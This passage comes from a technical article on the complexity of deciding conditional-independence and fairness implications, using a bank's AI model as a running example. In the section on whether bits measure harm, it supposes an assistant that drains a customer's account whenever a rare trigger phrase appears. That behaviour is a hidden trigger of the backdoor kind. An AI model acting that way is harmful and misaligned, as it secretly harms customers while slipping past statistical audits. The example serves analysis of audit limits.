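Tarski's algorithm can determine whether such numbers exist. Here they do not, so the implication holds. If Y may take three values, there are twelve unknowns and a solution exists.

Each extra binary variable doubles the number of unknown probabilities, from 8 for three variables to 1,024 for ten and about a billion for thirty. The time to solve such a system can grow doubly exponentially in the worst case, and Niepert considers the method infeasible even for small specifications.

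### Hardness with binary variables

Makowski proves that the problem is co-NEXPTIME-hard, even if all variables are binary. The class co-NEXPTIME contains the problems for which every "no" answer has evidence that a computer can check in exponential time. A problem is hard for this class if a computer can quickly translate every problem in the class into it. It follows that no polynomial-time algorithm can decide every implication between binary variables, even though the equations for independence have a very special form. Unlike many hardness results, this conclusion does not depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

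The best known upper bound is EXPSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory and no limit on time. A gap remains between the two bounds. The obvious way to prove that the answer is "no" is to give a table of probabilities that forms a counterexample, but some of those probabilities may be irrational and have no short exact description.

Makowski's proof starts from a puzzle about covering a square grid with tiles. The puzzle specifies which tiles may be neighbours, which tile goes in one corner, and the length k of the grid's side. The puzzle is hard because a huge k can be written in a few digits. Makowski translates each puzzle into an independence implication that fails exactly when a tiling exists.

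Makowski builds a grid out of random variables using a construction by Li. Positions are arranged in a ring, with a gap between each position and the next. Let X₁ be a random position, let V be a fair coin flip for left or right, and let X₂ be the gap on that side. Then V is independent of X₁ and of X₂, and any two of the three variables determine the third. Conversely, if X₁ and X₂ are uniform and V is a fair coin flip, these conditions force each value of X₁ to occur with exactly two values of X₂, and vice versa, so the possible pairs form one or more closed rings. Rings in two directions make a grid that wraps around at the edges. Limiting the variables to two values does not prevent this, because a group of 20 binary variables can label more than a million positions.

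Li had used the construction in 2021 to show that limiting the size of only some variables does not make the problem decidable. Without a limit on the size of the grid, no algorithm can decide whether some wrapped grid has a valid tiling. Li's proof requires a limit on only one variable, the coin, which must be binary. A bank therefore still has no general method if it knows that its decisions, groups and button presses are binary but sets no limit on the size of its files and messages.

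Every variable in a real computer has a limited size, so the bank could in principle state a limit for each one. But a message of 100 letters has more than 10¹⁴¹ possible values. The bank could replace each message with a few binary features, such as whether it mentions the customer's neighbourhood, but any guarantee would then cover only those features. If the guarantee relied on the features being binary, as the result about parity and separation does, it might fail when the messages are described in more detail.

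### Linear programs over entropies

Practical tools do not decide every case. The oldest kind, which Raymond Yeung introduced with a program called ITIP, treats the entropy of each group of variables as an unknown number. It tries to prove an inequality by adding up the premises and facts of the form I(X;Y|Z) ≥ 0. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve routinely, but it grows quickly with the number of variables. A specification with ten variables has 11,520 such facts about pairs of single variables, and one with fifteen has 860,160.

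If the program returns "yes", it has found a proof. If it returns "no", it has found numbers that obey all the basic inequalities but violate the conclusion, so there is no proof of this kind. The implication may still be true, because with four or more variables those numbers may not be the entropies of any random variables. This method misses the implication about the bank's two logs, which required Matúš's infinite family of inequalities.

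Hannula (2023), in *Information inequality problem over set functions*, notes that nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide if a given linear inequality between entropies, with no premises, is always valid. Replacing entropies with simpler functions gives quicker tests. One test assumes only that adding variables never lowers the entropy. It takes polynomial time, and any inequality that passes is valid, but one that fails may be valid too. Another test considers only variables made up of independent coins, some of which they share. Failing this test produces a true counterexample, but an inequality that passes may still be invalid. This second test is coNP-complete, about as hard as showing that a logical formula can never be true.

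### Combining refutation with proof

Niepert's program first runs the list test, which is always correct when it rejects an implication. Checking whether the premises' lists cover the conclusion's list is also coNP-complete, but modern logic solvers can do it for several hundred variables. If the test does not reject the implication, the program looks for a proof by counting how often each set appears on the lists.

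One of Niepert's examples is Studený's rule, which the semi-graphoid rules cannot derive. In the bank's version, the premises are S ⊥ B, S ⊥ B | (L₁, L₂), L₁ ⊥ L₂ | S and L₁ ⊥ L₂ | B, and the conclusion is L₁ ⊥ L₂.

| Set | Times on the premises' lists | Times on the conclusion's list | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {S} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {L₁} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
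| {L₂} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {S, B} | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| {L₁, L₂} | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last column is the sum of the lists for S ⊥ B | L₁, S ⊥ B | L₂ and L₁ ⊥ L₂ | (S, B). A statement's conditional mutual information is the sum of one number for each set on its list, so adding lists adds the corresponding conditional mutual informations. The total for the four premises therefore equals the total for the conclusion and these three statements. The premises make this total zero, and conditional mutual information is never negative, so the conclusion's is also zero and the conclusion holds. A linear program searches for such a decomposition, using only statements that passed the list test.

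For fifteen variables and 50 premises, this restriction reduced the average number of columns in the linear program from 860,160 to 11,024, and solving it took about 91 seconds. On random problems with five variables, the linear program left a small fraction undecided, and none when there were more than 40 premises. Nobody knows how typical these random problems are, so real specifications may be harder or easier.

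When the program finds neither a counterexample nor a decomposition, the answer is unknown. An earlier program by Bouckaert and Studený could reject valid implications, because it accepted as counterexamples some functions that don't come from any probability distribution.

### A prover that uses a language model

*Automated Proving of Shannon-Type Entropy Inequalities via Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the linear program with a search guided by a small language model. The model generates a term that cannot be negative, and a checker subtracts it from the inequality. The search keeps the most promising remainders and repeats. When nothing remains, the subtracted terms form a proof. In one case, the search proved an inequality with 22 terms and 14 variables in seven steps.

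The final test had 60 inequalities with 10 to 15 variables.

| Prover | Inequalities proved |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters, with search | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| PSITIP, a linear-program prover, with a limit of five minutes | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| GPT-5.5, prompted directly without search | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

PSITIP proved every inequality with 10 or 11 variables and none with more. The fine-tuned model proved 8 of the 10 that had 15 variables. But the test inequalities were all true, and like the training data, they were sums of terms of the kind the model proposes. Of 30 problems chosen for their difficulty, 16 were proved with the best search settings.

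A conditional independence statement is an equation that sets a conditional mutual information to zero, but the main test also included inequalities as premises. On a separate set whose premises were all equations, another linear-program prover, AITIP, proved every statement with up to 12 variables and 8 of 10 with 13, but only 1 of 20 with 14 or 15. Wong and colleagues give no result for the language model on this set, so it is uncertain whether the model has an advantage on independence specifications.

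A proof from the model is reliable because the checker verifies each step. If the model finds no proof, it may have proposed poor steps until the search ended. Its failure is therefore even less informative than a failure of the linear program, which rules out a proof from the basic inequalities.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

Counterfactual fairness does not reduce to a list of independence statements, so it needs a richer language. Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?*, study formulas about the probabilities of counterfactual events, for variables with finitely many values. The strict fairness requirement, that each customer's decision be the same in either group, becomes

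P(D₀ = 1 and D₁ = 0) = 0 and P(D₀ = 0 and D₁ = 1) = 0.

It follows that the offer rate is the same under both interventions on S, because

P(D₀ = 1) = P(D₀ = 1 and D₁ = 1) = P(D₁ = 1).

The reverse implication fails, as the morning rule showed. To decide in general whether an implication holds, an algorithm searches for a causal model that satisfies the requirements but violates the conclusion.

Mossé and colleagues prove that this search is no harder, in terms of complexity classes, than the corresponding one for ordinary probabilities. If formulas may only compare and add probabilities, the search is NP-complete, like finding a solution to a logical formula. If they may also multiply probabilities, it is as hard as deciding whether a list of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Both results concern deriving consequences. Mossé and colleagues stress that learning from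 data whether the requirements are true remains harder for counterfactuals.

A computer can search for real solutions to polynomial equations with a polynomial amount of memory. This is compatible with Makowski's result because the length of the input is measured differently in each case. If Z is a group of ten binary variables, D ⊥ S | Z is a short statement, but for binary D and S it becomes 1,024 equations when written out.

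*From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a summation sign to the language, so that short formulas can stand for long sums. The table gives the complexity of finding a model for formulas with this sign.

| Formulas may | Probabilities only | With interventions | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXPTIME |
| Add and multiply | succ-∃R | succ-∃R | succ-∃R |

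Each class in the top row contains the one to its left, and most researchers expect it to be strictly larger. NP^PP covers problems that combine guessing a solution with counting, and PSPACE covers those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXPTIME covers problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. succ-∃R contains all of these classes and covers problems that can be reduced to deciding whether an exponentially long list of polynomial equations with a short description has a real solution. *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality* (2023) had already established the first two entries of the bottom row.

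Independence statements involve multiplying probabilities, so a specification that contains them generally belongs in the bottom row. Adding counterfactual fairness to such a specification does not move it into a harder class. A specification with only fairness requirements like the one above needs no multiplication, so it belongs in the top row, where moving from interventions to counterfactuals raises the complexity.

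## Constraints that hold only approximately

Every implication so far requires premises that hold exactly, but a trained system rarely satisfies them exactly. Training adjusts many numerical weights, and a small change in almost any of them can make a decision slightly dependent on an attribute. Exact independence usually comes from the system's design, for example when the assistant never receives the attribute or anything related to it.

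Data cannot confirm exact independence either. Even if the decision D and the group S were independent, a log of 10,000 customers would show about 0.00007 bits of mutual information on average, by chance. The bank can conclude from such a log that the true figure is small, but not that it is zero.

### Testing conditional independence

Adding a condition makes testing much harder. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no general test of X ⊥ Y | Z works when Z is continuous. If a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every conditionally independent distribution, then it also reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z. It therefore does no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time. Collecting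 more data doesn't help, and neither does knowing that all the variables lie within fixed limits.

Informally, the reason is that a continuous variable can hide information. Take data in which X and Y are dependent given Z, and alter each value of Z very slightly so that its distant decimal places record X. The altered Z determines X, so X ⊥ Y | Z now holds. For any particular test, we can record X in decimal places so distant that the test's result almost never changes. A valid test rarely reports dependence on the altered data, so it rarely reports dependence on the original data either.

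An auditor can test unconditional independence by shuffling the values of Y among the cases many times and checking whether the link between X and Y is stronger in the real data than in nearly all the shuffled versions. To test independence conditional on Z, the auditor may shuffle only among cases that share a value of Z. If Z is continuous, almost no two cases do, so there is almost nothing to shuffle. If Z has only two values, many cases share each value and the method works. A bank's files fall between these extremes. Thirty yes-or-no fields allow about a billion different files, so even among a million customers, only about 470 pairs would have identical files if all files were equally likely.

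The theorem requires a test to be valid for every distribution, so an auditor who knows more about the distribution can do better. Shah and Peters note that a test is possible if one knows the distribution of X given Z. For example, suppose the auditors choose cases for review at random, taking 30% of applications for large loans and 10% of the rest. They can simulate many review lists by the same rule and check whether decisions differ more between reviewed and unreviewed cases on the real list than on the simulated ones.

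For other cases, Shah and Peters propose predicting X and Y separately from Z, then testing whether the prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid for large samples if the predictions are accurate enough, but it detects only dependence that leaves the errors correlated overall. The two-coin assistant would pass such a test of D ⊥ S | B, because its decision equals S when nobody presses the button and is the opposite of S when somebody does, so the two correlations cancel.

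### Leaks that add up

The bank can replace "zero bits" with "at most ε bits" and ask whether its conclusions survive. Call the conditional mutual information in a constraint its leak. Kenig and Suciu (2018), in *Integrity Constraints Revisited*, define an approximate implication with factor λ as one for which every distribution satisfies

leak of the conclusion ≤ λ × (total leak of the premises).

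The bank's audit requirements are a good case. Q ⊥ O and D ⊥ Q | O, where Q records whether a case is under review and O is what the assistant observes, together imply Q ⊥ D. The approximate version is

I(Q;D) ≤ I(Q;O) + I(Q;D|O).

By the chain rule, the right side equals the information that O and D together contain about Q, which is at least as much as D contains alone. The factor is therefore 1, so if each of the two premises leaks 0.01 bits, the conclusion leaks at most 0.02 bits.

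Deviations from the constraints also carry over with a factor of 1 when the conclusion is unwelcome. The auditors' and privacy officers' requirements on the file X, H(D|X) = 0 and I(D;X) = 0, together force the decision D to be constant. If each side accepts a deviation of 0.01 bits, then H(D) = H(D|X) + I(D;X) is at most 0.02 bits. For a yes-or-no decision, at most about one customer in 520 can then get a different answer from everyone else.

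The conflict between parity (D ⊥ S) and sufficiency (Y ⊥ S | D) is just as robust, because

I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;D) + I(S;Y|D).

In the loan table at the start, I(S;Y) is 0.125 bits. The assistant leaks 0.043 bits on parity and 0.082 bits on sufficiency, which add up to exactly this minimum. For the same customers, a different assistant could reduce one leak only by increasing the other.

The cyclic family and Studený's rule about the two logs also have factor 1, because their proofs show that the total leak of the premises equals a sum that includes the leak of the conclusion.

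John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of AI alignment, chain approximate independences in their research on "natural latents". A natural latent is a variable that makes the parts of a system approximately independent of one another and that one can approximately recover from different parts of it. For example, the temperature of a gas explains why readings in two corners of a room agree, and either reading reveals it. One of their results compares a variable T that each of two parts X₁ and X₂ nearly determines with any variable M that makes the parts nearly independent:

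H(T|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(T|X₁) + H(T|X₂).

If each term on the right is at most 0.01 bits, then knowing M leaves at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty about T. Two observers who describe the same system with different natural latents can therefore translate between those latents with little error. If M is constant and T is the bank's decision, the inequality gives an approximate version of the earlier conflict over the two logs.

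### Factors for different kinds of premise

Kenig (2021), in *Approximate Implication with d-Separation*, proves that every independence that follows from a causal diagram by d-separation has factor 1, meaning that it leaks no more than the premises' leaks added together. The premises are the diagram's independence statements, one for each variable. If a diagram has ten variables and each statement leaks 0.01 bits, no conclusion can leak more than 0.1 bits. Some distributions reach the bound, so the factor cannot be smaller in general.

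The table adds results from Kenig and Suciu and from Kenig (2023), in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*.

| Premises | Conclusion | Factor is at most |
|---|---|---|
| The statements of one causal diagram | Any | 1 |
| Statements that mention every variable, and functional dependences | A functional dependence | 1 |
| Statements that mention every variable, and functional dependences | X ⊥ Y \| Z | The number of variables in the smaller of X and Y |
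| Statements without conditions | X ⊥ Y \| Z | The number of variables in the smaller of X and Y |
| Any, if the implication follows from conditional mutual information being non-negative | Any | (2ⁿ)! for n variables |

The last bound is finite but useless in practice, since for four variables it is about 21 trillion. The true maximum may be far smaller. Kenig and Suciu give an implication with six variables that needs a factor of at least 3. Its conclusion is that one variable is constant, and one of its premises is that a second variable determines the first.

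### Conclusions that do not survive

The intersection rule infers that a decision is independent of two facts jointly if each fact adds no information about the decision once the other is known. The rule is valid when every combination of values is possible. Kenig proves that even then, small leaks in the premises can accompany a large leak in the conclusion, so no finite factor bounds the leak in the conclusion by the leaks in the premises.

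A simplified version of Kenig's example uses the district and branch codes again. Let the decision and both codes be bits that all agree in 99.4% of cases, and let each of the six other combinations have probability 0.1%. Given either code, the other reveals only 0.013 bits about the decision, so both premises nearly hold. But the two codes together reveal 0.98 bits, so the conclusion is far from true. If each rare combination instead has probability 0.001%, the first figure falls to 0.00026 bits and the second rises above 0.999. As the violations of the premises shrink, the codes get closer to being exact copies of each other, and the rule is false for exact copies.

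Several earlier conclusions relied on this rule, including the shortcut of keeping only the arrows that two diagrams share when they agree on the order of events, and the conflict between separation (D ⊥ S | Y) and sufficiency. If S, D and Y have the distribution just described, the groups' repayment rates are 0.4% and 99.6%, yet the assistant violates each requirement by only 0.013 bits. A very accurate predictor can therefore nearly satisfy both.

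Other implications lose their finite factor without any such condition on the distribution. Kenig and Suciu's four-variable counterexample concerns an implication that already appeared in connection with the bank's logs: S ⊥ B, L₁ ⊥ L₂ | S, L₁ ⊥ L₂ | B and B ⊥ L₁ | L₂ together imply L₁ ⊥ L₂. They consider this distribution:

| S | B | L₁ | L₂ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ − p |
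| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ − p |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | p |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | p |

The first log records a 1 when a customer from group 1 has a case without a button press, and the second records a 1 when a customer from group 0 has a case with a button press. The first three premises hold exactly, so B ⊥ L₁ | L₂ is the only one that does not.

| p | Total leak of the premises (bits) | Leak of the conclusion (bits) | Ratio |
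|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.079 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.00029 | 0.0098 | 34 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000029 | 0.0010 | 346 |

The ratio grows without limit as p shrinks, so no fixed multiple of the premises' leak bounds the conclusion's leak in every case. But the conclusion's leak still shrinks, roughly in proportion to the square root of the premises' leak. Matúš's infinite family of inequalities, which proved the exact implication, also bounds the conclusion's leak. If each premise leaks at most δ bits and B is binary, the k-th inequality limits the conclusion's leak to (k + 3)δ + 1/k bits. With δ = 0.0001 and k = 100, this is about 0.02. So to guarantee a leak of at most about 0.02 bits by this method, the bank must keep each premise's leak two hundred times smaller.

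The bank could also add the premise that B ⊥ L₂ | L₁ holds approximately, and the first of Matúš's inequalities then gives a factor of 2. In the counterexample with p = 0.01, this premise fails by 0.92 bits.

Csirmaz (2026), in *Revisiting the Stability of the Ingleton Inequality*, finds a similar square-root pattern for a related inequality:

I(L₁;L₂) ≤ I(L₁;L₂|S) + I(L₁;L₂|B) + I(S;B).

This inequality can fail in general, but it holds if L₁ ⊥ S | L₂ and L₂ ⊥ S | L₁. Csirmaz proves that if I(L₁;S | L₂) + I(L₂;S | L₁) is at most 1/k² of I(L₁;L₂), for a whole number k greater than 1, then the left side exceeds the right by at most 3/k of I(L₁;L₂). For example, if the sum is at most 1/900 of I(L₁;L₂), the excess is at most a tenth of I(L₁;L₂).

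Kenig and Suciu also prove a general guarantee. For every ε > 0 there is a λ such that

leak of the conclusion ≤ λ × (total leak of the premises) + ε × (joint entropy of all the variables).

The guarantee applies only if the implication also holds for limits of entropy functions. An entropy function lists the joint entropy of every group of variables. A limit is a list of numbers that entropy functions can approach arbitrarily closely, even if no actual variables have exactly those entropies. Kenig and Suciu cite an example by Kaced and Romashchenko of an implication that holds for every distribution but fails for a limit. Then the premises' leaks can approach zero while the conclusion's leak stays above a fixed positive amount, so no nonzero tolerance on the premises guarantees a smaller leak in the conclusion.

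### Why approximate implication is undecidable

Yashfe (2025), in *On the Recognition Problem for Limits of Entropy Functions*, proves that no algorithm can decide whether given numbers are a limit of joint entropies. The input is a whole number for each group of variables. These numbers are a limit if, for every ε > 0, there are random variables whose joint entropies are all within ε of them.

Yashfe notes that approximate implication is undecidable, as exact implication is. An implication holds approximately if the leak of the conclusion approaches zero whenever the entropy functions approach a limit and the leaks of the premises approach zero. For the proof, Yashfe cites a theorem that Kühne and Yashfe stated for exact independence, but the argument carries over to limits.

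The argument turns a matroid into a list of premises. Variables must be independent if their elements are independent in the matroid, and each variable in a circuit, which is a dependent set whose proper subsets are all independent, must be a function of the others. The joint entropy of a circuit therefore equals the sum of the entropies of all but one of its variables. This holds whichever variable is left out, so all the variables in a circuit have equal entropy. In the matroids that the proof uses, any two elements share a circuit, so all the variables have equal entropy and their joint entropies are proportional to the matroid's ranks.

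If the ranks are a limit of entropy functions, the leaks of the premises can approach zero while the entropy of each variable approaches one bit. Otherwise, the premises force every variable to be constant, even in the limit. An algorithm for approximate implication could tell these two cases apart, so by Yashfe's theorem no such algorithm exists.

So no algorithm can decide whether an implication has a finite factor λ. In the first case, no finite multiple of the leaks bounds the entropy of a variable. In the second case, some finite multiple must. Otherwise, there would be distributions with arbitrarily small leaks relative to their entropy, and after rescaling they would approach a limit in which the premises hold but the variables are not constant, which the second case rules out.

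Like Kühne and Yashfe's earlier proof, Yashfe's encodes a group in a matroid. When the constraints hold exactly, there are reversible maps between the values of the random variables. A limit may not come from any actual variables, so these maps may not be available. Yashfe instead proves that limits obey a version of Desargues's theorem, a classical result about two triangles whose corners lie on three lines through one point, and uses it to reconstruct the group's multiplication from the ranks.

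A search is also less informative than in the exact case, where one counterexample disproves an implication. A single distribution with small leaks in the premises and a larger leak in the conclusion, as in the bank's logs, does not show that the conclusion fails in the limit. The theorem also does not cover fixed tolerances, such as whether the conclusion's leak is always below 0.1 bits when the premises' leaks are below 0.01 bits.

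### Whether bits measure harm

Even a guaranteed limit on the leak may not limit the harm. Suppose a certain phrase appears in one case in a million, and the assistant empties the customer's account exactly when it appears. The phrase determines whether the theft happens, yet their mutual information is only 0.000021 bits because both are rare. An assistant that formally greets 60% of one group and 40% of another group of equal size leaks 0.029 bits about group membership, more than a thousand times as much. A limit of 0.01 bits would therefore forbid the greetings but permit the theft. It would also permit any other disaster that a trigger always causes, as long as the trigger appears in no more than about one case in 1,160.

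A limit in bits also limits expected harm if the stakes are bounded. By Pinsker's inequality, a leak of 0.01 bits between two variables changes the probability of any event that depends on them by at most 5.9 percentage points, compared with independent variables that have the same individual distributions. If every outcome's utility lies between 0 and 20, the average utility changes by at most about 1.2. But if the worst outcome has a utility of minus a million, the bound is about 59,000, which is too large to rule out serious harm.

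Small leaks also add up with repeated use. Suppose each message to an outside lender is a bit that matches the customer's group 55.9% of the time, with independent errors, and so leaks 0.01 bits. A lender with 1,000 messages about the same customer can guess the group that most of them indicate, and will be wrong for only about one customer in 10,000. The bank therefore needs to limit the total leak as well as the leak from each message.

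For rare disasters, a designer can limit ratios of probabilities. The bank might require that no decision be more than 1.1 times as likely with one value of a variable as with another. The assistant that responds to the phrase violates this requirement however rare the phrase is, because the phrase raises the probability of theft from 0 to 1. Ratio limits also multiply when combined. Suppose a review makes each observation at most 1.1 times as likely and, given the observations, makes each decision at most 1.1 times as likely. Then it makes each decision at most 1.21 times as likely overall.

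Such a limit is harder to check from samples, because every rare value of the variable matters. A phrase that appears once in a million cases has a 99% chance of not appearing in a test of 10,000 cases.
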